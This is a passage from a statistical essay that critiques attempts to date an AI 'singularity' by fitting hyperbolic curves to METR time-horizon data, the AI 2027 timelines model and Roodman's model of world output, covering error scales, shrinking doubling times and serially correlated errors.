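Valentin2026 reported that exponents above 3 fitted the horizons even better than 3 did, but stopped at 3 for reasons outside the data. Critical exponents in physics are usually around 1, so Valentin2026 was wary of large ones. Another reason was a suggestion by Nikola Jurkovic of METR that a model able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability should be able to do any cognitive task. If so, the blow-up should come within a few months of the one-month threshold. At q = 3 the gap is 3.6 months, which Valentin2026 already considered a stretch.

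This second argument mixes two measures, because Jurkovic's threshold is for 80% success and the curve was for 50%. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If that ratio stayed constant, the 80% curve would have the same blow-up date but reach a one-month horizon later. The gap between the two would shrink from 3.6 to 2.1 months for q = 3, and from 7.4 to 4.8 months for q = 4. A limit of "a few months" might then allow q = 4, which would move the latest permitted date from November 2026 to May 2027. Jurkovic also replied that the post had misread the suggestion.

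Valentin2026 notes with amusement that the q = 3 date fell within two days of von Foerster's 13 November 2026. This is a coincidence, since the date moves by half a year with each unit of q, and q = 3 was the largest exponent the post allowed.

### The dates that have passed

Three of the five dates have passed. If we take a month of work as 167 hours, we can calculate k for each curve from the published table, and then the horizon that the curve implied at other times. All five curves give about 2.3 hours for GPT-5, as does an exponential that another LessWrong user, gjm, fitted to the same data.

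| Curve | GPT-3, May 2020 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q = 1 | 6 minutes | after t_s | after t_s |
| q = 2 | 2 minutes | 21 hours | after t_s |
| q = 3 | 1 minute | 10 hours | after t_s |
| q = 4 | 36 seconds | 8 hours | 330 hours |
| q = 5 | 24 seconds | 7 hours | 120 hours |
| Exponential | 0.6 seconds | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Measured or estimated | about 10 seconds | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

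The q = 1 date was the first to fail. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 18 days after the horizon should have become infinite. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives METR's estimate of the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

METR's results are less useful for the q = 2 date, 6 May 2026, because its tasks had become too easy. In January, METR (2026) had already said that its enlarged suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Two days after the predicted blow-up, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. But the model failed often enough on shorter tasks to show that its horizon was finite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours.

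Newsroom America reported that METR's November update, five days after the q = 3 date, still showed exponential growth on some tasks. The 40 hours in the table is a rough figure, based on the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, but the q = 4 curve is already about eight times too high and the q = 5 curve about three times too high. The exponential fitted in August 2025 is too low, so the horizon has grown somewhat faster than that fit implied.

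Of the curves in the table, q = 3 best predicted the horizon measured in February 2026, giving 10 hours against a measured 12. A forecaster checking the curves then would have had some reason to trust its November date for the singularity. But the measurement also fit a faster exponential, and a curve that was right about the horizon six months ahead turned out to be badly wrong about the singularity nine months after that.

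In the post, "singularity" meant only that AI could do any cognitive task that a professional software engineer can do, not that AI would improve itself without limit. AI hadn't reached even that level by November, at least for work inside AI companies. Naam reports that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

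### Raw errors and logarithmic errors

The post's main evidence for a hyperbola was that its squared error was much smaller than an exponential's, but this difference came from the mismatch gjm had found in the code. The code fitted only the exponential to the logarithms of the data, then measured both curves' errors on the raw scale.

gjm refitted both curves both ways and got these total errors:

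| Curve | Fitted to raw values | Fitted to logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 0.1067 | 1.2915 |
| Hyperbola | 0.2088 (with q = 2) | about 6.9 |

The original comparison set the hyperbola's 0.2088 against the exponential's 1.2915. When both curves are treated the same way, the exponential has the smaller error on either scale. An earlier calculation by gjm put the hyperbola's raw error at 0.141, which doesn't change the ranking. Valentin2026 checked the code, agreed completely and added a correction at the top of the post, saying that the theoretical motivation still stood but had no experimental support yet.

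One clue to the mistake was that the post reported better fits for hyperbolas with larger exponents q, but the worst fit for the exponential. This is very unlikely if all the errors are on one scale. The best-fitting hyperbola approaches an exponential as q increases, so if the fit keeps improving, the exponential must fit best.

How strongly 0.2088 and 0.1067 favor the exponential depends on the number of effective points. Both curves have two free constants, so neither has an advantage in flexibility. With a dozen points and independent errors of equal size, the exponential would have about 56 times the likelihood of the hyperbola. But on the raw scale the last few horizons almost entirely determine the fit, and with only four effective points the ratio falls below 4.

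gjm's comparison is also mainly evidence against small exponents. In the table of predictions, the q = 2 curve gives GPT-3 a horizon of two minutes. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, gives two seconds for 80% success, which would be roughly ten seconds at 50% if we use GPT-5's ratio between the two. On the raw scale this twelvefold miss counts no more than missing GPT-5's horizon by two minutes. On the logarithmic scale it is enormous. To match GPT-3 and GPT-5 exactly, a curve with q = 2 would have to blow up in mid-October 2025, about ten weeks after GPT-5's release, instead of May 2026. A curve that steep near its last observations fits them badly if anything is slightly off, which is probably why the error of 6.9 is so large.

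At q = 5 the same two-point calculation gives June 2027 instead of December 2027. With the exponent fixed, counting the early points more heavily therefore makes the date about half a year earlier in both cases. If the exponent can vary, counting them more heavily makes the date later, because the early points favor larger exponents, which give later dates. A curve that titotal fitted closely to METR's 80% horizons has an exponent of about 7.9 and blows up in 2029. The error scale can therefore move the date in either direction, depending on whether the analyst fixes the exponent.

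METR had made a similar comparison before the post appeared. In its March 2025 paper, it fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential trends to models released since 2019, and METR says the exponential fit much better than the other two. These comparisons don't rule out acceleration, because gjm also tried a double exponential, whose logarithm grows exponentially, and it looked almost identical to the exponential over the data and had a similar error, but predicted much faster growth later.

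### Choosing the scale

Least squares works best when the errors are about the same size throughout the record, so the analyst should choose the scale that comes closest to this. For time horizons this is clearly the logarithmic scale. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends 3 hours below the estimate and more than 15 hours above it, while GPT-3's ten-second horizon can't have been wrong by 3 hours. As factors, the same interval runs from 2.7 times smaller than the estimate to 4.2 times larger, which is still lopsided, but much less so. Models also differ from any smooth trend by percentages. For example, one developer may be a third ahead of the trend and another a quarter behind it.

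Raw errors are appropriate when an instrument's absolute error is the same at every level, as with a pressure gauge that is accurate to within one unit whether it reads 5 or 500. They can also make sense for a short-range forecast if the harm from a mistake depends on its absolute size. A company ordering electricity for next year cares how many megawatts it will be short, and it has no reason to care about a large percentage error in the fit for 2019.

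A plain logarithmic fit gives every model the same weight, although some measurements are much less precise than others. In a second correction to the post, Valentin2026 acknowledged that a proper fit would need METR's confidence intervals. The logarithmic standard error for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 0.6, so a model with an error of 0.3 would get four times the weight. Weighting the models this way makes the date less certain, because the newest horizons would give the best evidence of a blow-up but have the widest intervals.

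The analyst has to fit and score both curves on the same scale. Scoring them on later data, as Epoch did when it compared eight curves, is a further safeguard.

### Doubling times that shrink

Forecasters often describe acceleration without an exponent, by saying that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth in different words. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1, then the total time for infinitely many doublings is

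T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r).

On a hyperbola with exponent q, each doubling reduces the remaining time by a factor of 2^(−1/q), so the next doubling is shorter by the same factor:

r = 2^(−1/q), or q = ln 2/(−ln r).

With a first doubling of four months, the formula gives these dates:

| Each doubling is shorter by | r | Equivalent exponent q | Months until t_s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 8 |
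| 21% | 0.79 | 3 | 19 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 4.3 | 27 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 6.6 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 13.5 | 80 |

If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last (r = 0.95), the curve reaches infinity 40 months later than if each takes 10% less (r = 0.90). The two rates are hard to distinguish from past data. Four doublings, which multiply the horizon by 16, take 14.8 months at r = 0.95 and 13.8 months at r = 0.90, compared with 16 months at a constant doubling time. A one-month delay in a single release could hide the difference between the two rates.

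The formula also explains why people who would reject a simple hyperbola may accept "10% shorter each time" as a modest assumption. The equivalent exponent is 6.6, and few people have an intuition about whether that is reasonable. Both descriptions imply that the quantity becomes infinite on a specific date.

### The timelines model behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use such a series is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025 with a quantitative supplement on timelines. The supplement predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon until it reached a threshold. Eli Lifland set the threshold at ten years, and Jurkovic, who also worked on the forecast, set it at one and a half months.

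The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave a weight of 40% to 45% to a "superexponential" option, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and roughly as much to an exponential. titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out in June 2025 that the supplement gave no equation for the superexponential option, and derived one. In the notation used here it is

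H(t) = H₀·[1 − (1 − r)·t/T]^(ln 2/ln r),

where H₀ is the starting horizon and t is the time since the start. The bracket reaches zero at t = T/(1 − r), which is 45 months for the model's best guesses. After that the formula gives complex numbers. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the computed horizon was −2542 − 11372i.

The blow-up date in this equation doesn't depend on H₀ or on the threshold. As titotal pointed out, a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years would still give a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The table below shows how many months the horizon takes to reach each forecaster's threshold.

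| r | One and a half months (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) | Infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 1 (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |

At r = 0.90, the two thresholds are 80 times apart in task length but only about eight months apart in time, so a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder would need hardly affects the forecast. With exponential growth, the same disagreement moves the forecast by more than two years.

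titotal's other main objection was that the first version of the model treated the 10% as known. The model drew the initial doubling time from a range of 2.5 to 9 months (an 80% interval), which puts the blow-up between 25 and 90 months away. Varying the reduction between 5% and 15% with the doubling time at its best guess gives 30 to 90 months. The uncertainty that the model left out was therefore nearly as large as the uncertainty it included. It also left out any uncertainty in the starting horizon.

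### The starting horizon

A Reddit user tested the model by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which makes present AI 60 billion times weaker. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026, which looks absurd. In the superexponential option alone, the change delays Lifland's ten-year threshold from 37 months to about 45.

Lifland at first defended the result, arguing that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different forecasts and that the most likely date had other causes. After looking at the superexponential runs separately, Lifland agreed that the behavior was probably wrong. The forecasters had chosen the 10% with present horizons in mind and would have given much less weight to such fast acceleration if AI's horizon were still measured in nanoseconds.

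That reply identifies the problem fairly well. On a hyperbola, the doubling time depends on the level, so a lower starting point on the same curve has a longer doubling time. Starting from 15 nanoseconds on the model's curve, the first doubling takes about 16 years and the blow-up is 163 years away. The Reddit test changed the horizon but kept the 4.5-month doubling time, so it used a different curve. The test does show that the model would predict a blow-up within a few years for any quantity doubling every few months, however far it was from a level that mattered, but it doesn't show that a hyperbola must ignore present ability.

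The same property affects the choice of what to measure. Naam finds that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the tasks that models handle inside OpenAI. If that factor were constant, it would delay an exponential's arrival at any threshold by five doublings, or about 20 months at four months each. It would not move a blow-up date, because a curve divided by 33 still goes to infinity on the same date. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, the real-world series grows at a different rate and would need its own fit.

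### Evidence for the shrinking

One of the supplement's reasons for expecting doublings to get faster was that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had fallen, reportedly from seven months for GPT-4 to about one month for Grok 3. titotal showed that a shrinking delay counts against faster doublings, because it makes growth look faster than it was when horizons are plotted against release dates. If two models come out 24 months apart, but the first had waited seven months and the second only one, developers finished them 30 months apart. Lifland agreed to withdraw the argument.

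Another reason was that the recent doubling time, about 3.5 months, was half the long-run figure of seven months. This is evidence that growth sped up, but many other curves would also produce it. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three constants, to METR's data. The first was the model's superexponential, with an initial doubling time of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4%, and the second had no blow-up date. Their fits were almost indistinguishable, but the first predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second a horizon of a few months.

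titotal then drew six curves with different stories behind them and worked out when each would reach the two thresholds. METR's long-run exponential reached them in 2031 and 2035. An exponential at the recent, faster rate did so in mid-2027 and mid-2029, and a curve that levelled off at ten hours never did. Two curves with a blow-up date reached at least Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026. One of them used the supplement's own median values, and it can now be ruled out, since the best 80% horizon METR had measured by that spring was four hours and the threshold is about 250.

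This curve was so fast partly because the model counted acceleration twice. It assumed both that each doubling would take less time than the last and that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. It applied the research speed-up to the exponential option too, so even that curve grew faster than exponentially. In Lifland's version of the supplement's other method, removing the speed-up moved the median about four years later.

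The published graph made the model harder to check. It showed a superexponential line through METR's data that reached four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the line. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in April 2026, about four months later than the line showed. But the line was not an output of the model. Its caption gave a reduction of 15%, not 10%, and Lifland confirmed to titotal that it was meant only as a rough illustration. Without the research speed-up, the model's best guesses give four hours after 15.5 months, around the middle of 2026, and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives it after 18 months. The real result came slightly earlier than either, and it isn't much help in deciding which was right.

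### The reply

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked titotal, awarded a $500 bounty for the mistakes found and promised corrections. But they still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, and thought that even someone very confident that the horizon had no built-in acceleration should give it a probability of more than 10%.

Much of the disagreement was about whether to model things that nobody can yet measure. titotal wanted either a strong theory behind the curve or a demonstrated fit to past data, and recommended plans that don't depend on a particular date. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that every forecast of this kind needs some intuitive estimates, and writing them down is better than leaving them vague. They conceded that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally include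 uncertainty about it, but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible.

Their case for publishing is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the width of the published range. A simulation that draws thousands of values for some constants but fixes the shape of the curve will produce a smooth distribution of dates, and readers can't tell from that distribution how much depends on the fixed shape. A commenter who isolated the superexponential runs argued that the two accelerating assumptions dominated the result and belonged at the front of the write-up. Lifland agreed that they deserved more prominence.

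An updated model, published on the website in the same month as the critique, did treat the reduction as uncertain. Lifland had earlier found by eye that doing so made little difference. In the table of thresholds, varying the reduction from 5% to 15% moves the arrival time for a horizon of one and a half months by only a year, compared with five years for the blow-up itself, which may explain the small effect. The update also let the acceleration begin at a later, randomly chosen horizon, because Lifland thought the case for faster doublings was stronger for very long tasks. Its medians for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, depending on the method.

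### Revisions through 2026

The forecasts have since moved both earlier and later, and the milestones below differ. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and a "superhuman AI researcher" could also replace the company's human researchers.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2029 or 2030, by method |
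| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (both) |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models in December 2025. It put full coding automation three to five years later than they had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. The date still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. When one user set the new model to exponential growth, by making every doubling of the horizon equally hard, it predicted no automated coder until 2042.

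A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo had cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut it to 4.5. In the simple series with r = 0.90, a cut from 5.5 months to 4 moves the blow-up from 55 months away to 40. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, but this moves the date much less because it applies so late in an accelerating curve.

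By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had stopped relying mainly on time horizons and instead preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It gave two reasons, both of which titotal's critique had touched on. It said that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreements about how superexponential the trend is lead to "vastly different predictions".

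The simple version of the new method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This calculation has no blow-up date, and, as one would expect, a higher present uplift shortens the wait. The wait is 13 months with a present uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, and 44 months with 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as about the lowest plausible value.

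Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be, because the same people chose the constants for every method. They said they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing them, but might have been unconsciously biased.

The next revision came within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed to calculate that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, their most aggressive distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They treated the result as a sign that the model was wrong, though it could have been chance, and listed possible faults in its structure as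 well as its constants. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying that the previous median for that milestone was about 2030.

The November update reported several methods, whose dates differ by more than a year. A linear extrapolation of "research taste" (skill at choosing which ideas to pursue) gives July or September 2027. An exponential fitted to staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the median later, because those runs had slower growth. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close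 to one existed by the end of 2028.

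## Errors that are shared or carried forward

Even with the right curve and error scale, an interval can be much too narrow if the errors in different observations are related. The standard formulas assume independent errors, so that a value that is too high one year doesn't make the next year's value any more likely to be too high. Standard errors shrink as we add observations because independent errors partly cancel, but errors that persist from one observation to the next cancel much less.

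Serial correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the errors in neighbouring observations. If it fades geometrically with distance (ρ, then ρ², then ρ³), n observations tell us about as much about an average as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With 20 observations and ρ = 0.8, this effective sample size is 20 × 0.2/1.8, or about 2. The information falls by a factor of nine, so the true standard error is about three times the one that the usual formula gives.

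The factor is a little different for a blow-up date, because the date isn't an average. The table below uses the 20-point example again, with typical errors still 5% but a serial correlation of 0.8. The middle column shows what you would typically get from ordinary least squares, with the error size estimated from the scatter around the curve.

| Estimated from the data | Reported standard error of t_s | Actual standard error |
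| --- | --- | --- |
| t_s only | 0.16 years | 0.48 years |
| t_s and k | 0.42 years | 1.2 years |
| t_s, k and q | 2.6 years | 6.1 years |

In the second row, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true date little more than half the time.

Persistent errors make the date less certain. In the last row, the actual standard error is 6.1 years, compared with 4.1 for independent errors. Persistent errors also make the data look more accurate than they are, because a run of errors in the same direction resembles a trend and the fitted curve follows it. The scatter around the curve is then only about 3%, although the real errors are 5%. A very close fit to a short series is therefore weak evidence that the date is precise.

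### Rolling totals and interpolated history

Some series have serial correlation because of how they are constructed. In a rolling 12-month count plotted every month, neighbouring totals share 11 of their 12 months. If the monthly errors are independent, the errors in neighbouring totals have a correlation of 11/12, while the errors in totals a year apart are uncorrelated because those totals have no months in common.

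Putting 11/12 into the formula above gives an effective sample size of 2.6 for the 60 points. This is too low, because the formula assumes that correlations trail off gradually, while these drop to zero after a year. Adding up the actual correlations gives about 60/12 = 5, or one for each year. An interval calculated as if all 60 points were independent is therefore too narrow by a factor of about 3.5. The paper count in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* was a rolling total of this kind, so its interval is too narrow for the same reason unless its points are at least a year apart.

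A 12-month rolling total also lags by six months, because it corresponds to the middle of its window. A hyperbola fitted to such totals will put t_s about six months late. Fitting the monthly counts instead avoids both problems.

Interpolation creates extra points in a similar way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) assembled estimates of gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year) by multiplying population by income per person. The series has 22 dates between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE. Three of the income figures for those dates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, one is an assumed subsistence level of $400 a year, and Roodman interpolated the other 18 by assuming that income rose and fell with population.

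This assumption can produce a change in the wrong direction. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in the interpolated series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Errors at neighbouring dates are also related, since they depend on the same two anchors and the same rule.

Comparing different historians' estimates of past world population reveals only part of their error. Published figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that many authors copied or adjusted earlier ones, so the agreement partly reflects shared errors. One widely used database puts the uncertainty at ±25% for 1700 and ±75% for AD 1.

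### One set of tasks for every AI model

METR's time horizons for different models also share errors, because every model attempts the same tasks. METR's March post describes about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. To get a confidence interval, METR resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and recomputes the horizon. The interval often extends a factor of two in each direction.

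METR runs this procedure separately for each model. The resulting intervals are fine for describing one model's uncertainty, but they don't show which errors the models share. A forecaster who fits a curve to the horizons and treats their intervals as independent will misestimate the uncertainty in the trend.

The error in the trend can be smaller or larger than that calculation suggests. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by 30%, every horizon would be 30% too long, which wouldn't move the blow-up date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the 2026 reanalysis that compared four shapes of growth, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Yet correcting them changes its forecasts by no more than about a year, because the correction mostly lowers all the horizons by a similar factor.

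In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR says that comparisons between models have slightly smaller error bars because the models' errors are correlated. If two horizon estimates have equal standard errors and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.63 times that of either one, rather than 1.41 times, as it would be if the errors were independent.

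Errors in estimated task times cancel between two models only if they affect both. An early model's horizon depends mainly on tasks that take people minutes, while a recent model's depends on tasks that take hours. Overestimating how long the longest tasks take therefore raises only the newest horizons, which have the most influence on the fitted singularity date, t_s.

In the 20-point example with the exponent known to be 1, making only the last three values 10% too high moves the fitted date 1.3 years earlier, which puts the true date outside the nominal interval of ±1.2 years.

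METR found this pattern in its tests. To correct roughly for noisy task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 36% under the standard curve. But when METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. METR's fitting mistake had also shortened the horizons of weak models, which made the whole trend steeper.

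In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

Another shared error comes from using human time to measure difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Testing more models on the same tasks would not remove this distortion.

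Here the distortion probably hides acceleration. By Lee's figures, horizons grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, mostly through the easy stretch. Over the next 14 months they grew 18-fold, to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, through the hard stretch. If that last figure is even roughly right, ability accelerated more than the horizons did.

### Shocks that change the path

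All the errors so far are measurement errors, which affect what we know about y but not y itself. Process noise changes y, so later growth starts from the new level.

On the simple hyperbola, the time remaining until the blow-up is k/y. If a war destroys 10% of y with 40 years remaining, the remaining time rises to 40/0.9, or about 44.4 years, so the blow-up comes about 4.4 years later. If a statistician instead reports y as 10% too low, the true date doesn't change, and later readings help correct the estimate.

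Process noise makes the date uncertain even for a forecaster who has perfect measurements and knows the growth law, because the shocks between now and t_s haven't happened yet. Suppose that independent shocks change y by a typical fraction s each year. A shock changes the remaining time T by about the same fraction, and adding up the variances until T reaches zero gives

standard deviation of t_s ≈ s·√(T³/3).

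With 5% shocks, this is 0.9 years when 10 years remain and 7.3 years when 40 remain. Better data can't reduce it.

After a shock, y stays above or below its old path for a long time, so its deviations from any smooth curve are serially correlated. One remedy is to model each observation given the previous one, which makes past shocks part of the starting point. The economist Michael Kremer did this for world population in 1993, using least squares on the growth rates between observations.

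Roodman objects that Kremer's method attaches a separate error to each growth rate without accounting for how shocks compound within a long interval. In simulated histories, estimates of the strength of the acceleration had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's. Roodman's model generated the histories, so his method was bound to do well, but the size of the difference is still informative.

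### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman's model is a stochastic differential equation, which describes growth as a steady tendency plus continual random shocks. With Y for GWP, it is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW.

- **s·Y^(1+B)** is growth from reinvesting output, where s is now the rate of reinvestment. If B is positive, a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate. On its own, this term gives a hyperbola with exponent q = 1/B.
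- **δ·Y** is a constant percentage loss or gain. A negative δ represents depreciation, such as machines wearing out or knowledge being lost.
- **dW** is the random shock in each instant. Shocks at different times are independent, and over a year they add up to a random number with a standard deviation of 1.
- **σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))** sets the size of the shocks, which grow with the economy.

Roodman chose the last expression because it makes the equation solvable. He acknowledges that it also ties the size of the shocks to the strength of the acceleration, which may misrepresent how random history has been.

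The solution uses X = Y^(−B), which makes a hyperbola straight when plotted on the vertical axis of a reciprocal plot. In the fitted model, X falls at a nearly constant rate with random fluctuations, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. The distribution of X after any length of time has an exact formula, so the same equation can handle the 5,000-year gap at the start of the data and the 9-year gap at the end.

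The preferred fit covers 10,000 BCE to 2019, with roughly one observation per decade after 1950. It gives B = 0.55, equivalent to an exponent of about 1.8, and a median blow-up date of 2047. Roodman's less technical essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives a 95% range of ±16 years.

The ±16 years describes how well the data determine the median date of the blow-up, though readers could easily mistake it for a 95% chance that the blow-up will come between 2031 and 2063. Even if we knew the model's constants exactly, future shocks would spread the dates around that median, and the paper's formulas put about 95% of them between 2038 and 2062. Combining the two sources of uncertainty gives a 95% range about 40 years wide.

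Starting from 2019, the probability in the model that a blow-up never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹. It is so small because growth can fail only if depreciation comes to outweigh reinvestment. In the fitted model, that happens when output is below about $70 million a year, roughly a millionth of its 2019 level. Random shocks of the size in the model would essentially never reduce output that much. The probability doesn't account for changes in B or s, which are the more likely way for the forecast to fail. Roodman states that the simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

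The choice of data affects the results much more than a figure like 10⁻⁶⁹ would suggest.

| Data | B | Median blow-up date | Standard error of the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |

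Switching from decade to yearly data moves the median by 19 or 26 years. If the model were correct, the switch should make little difference, since the equation accounts for the spacing between observations. Roodman suggests that yearly data contain short-term cycles, in which output departs from a trend and returns to it, while the model treats every departure as permanent.

### How output compared with the model

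If a model is correct, each new observation is equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predicted distribution, regardless of earlier observations. Roodman tested this, and all four fits failed the test for serial correlation, the preferred fit with a p-value of 0.007.

The failures follow a historical pattern. When Roodman fitted the model only to data before each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while the four values since 1990 were all low. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. The standard errors in the table are probably too small because they assume that such departures are independent.

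Recent growth has fallen short of the preferred fit, which implies about 6.5% a year at the 2019 level of output, compared with 2.9% in the data. With data only through 2000, the median singularity date was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. An alternative set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, gave 2022, which has passed.

In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Davidson asks whether to trust the model over standard extrapolations, which put growth at about 3% a year or less. Davidson notes that the model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2043. The recent record favours the standard extrapolations for the near term, because the model was already predicting more than twice the actual growth rate when its data ended. That record is weaker evidence on whether growth could accelerate again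 later.

Roodman acknowledges the model's weaknesses. It uses a single variable, so it can't represent the long period in which population growth absorbed most gains in output and kept incomes near subsistence. When fitted to income per person alone, it gives a median date of 2028. This conflicts with the 2047 date for total output, because infinite income per person would make total output infinite too. Roodman considers the model less suitable for income per person, and it fits that data less well.

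The model also assumes that innovations spread instantly, that people don't change how much they invest as conditions change, and that natural resources don't limit growth. In a separate simulation, Roodman let economic activity use up natural resources, and the approaching explosion turned into a collapse. Roodman therefore treats the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse.

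The same history can also be read as a sequence of exponential phases, each faster than the last. Growth would then exceed a smooth hyperbola's predictions when a new phase took over and fall below them once the phase settled at a constant rate, which is the pattern in Roodman's test. Such a history has no blow-up date unless new phases keep arriving at ever shorter intervals.

### What the remedies need

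Generalised least squares accounts for correlation between errors when fitting the curve. If each error is ρ times the previous one plus a new, independent error, the method subtracts ρ times the previous observation from each observation, does the same to the curve's values, and fits the transformed curve to the transformed observations. Only the independent errors remain, so the usual formulas apply again.

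It is hard to estimate ρ from a short series. The fitted curve absorbs part of the persistent error, so the residuals are less correlated than the errors. When the true ρ is 0.8, the residuals from a straight line fitted to 20 points give an estimate of only about 0.54 on average. Using that estimate would widen the interval by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3. A curve with three free parameters absorbs even more of the error. For short series, it's better to show the interval for several plausible values of ρ than to rely on one estimate.

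A block bootstrap resamples runs of consecutive residuals. The blocks must be long enough to preserve the correlation, and there must be enough of them to give varied samples. With ρ = 0.8, the correlation takes about ten observations to fall to 0.1. A 20-point series contains only two separate blocks of that length, too few to give a good estimate of how different the series might have been.

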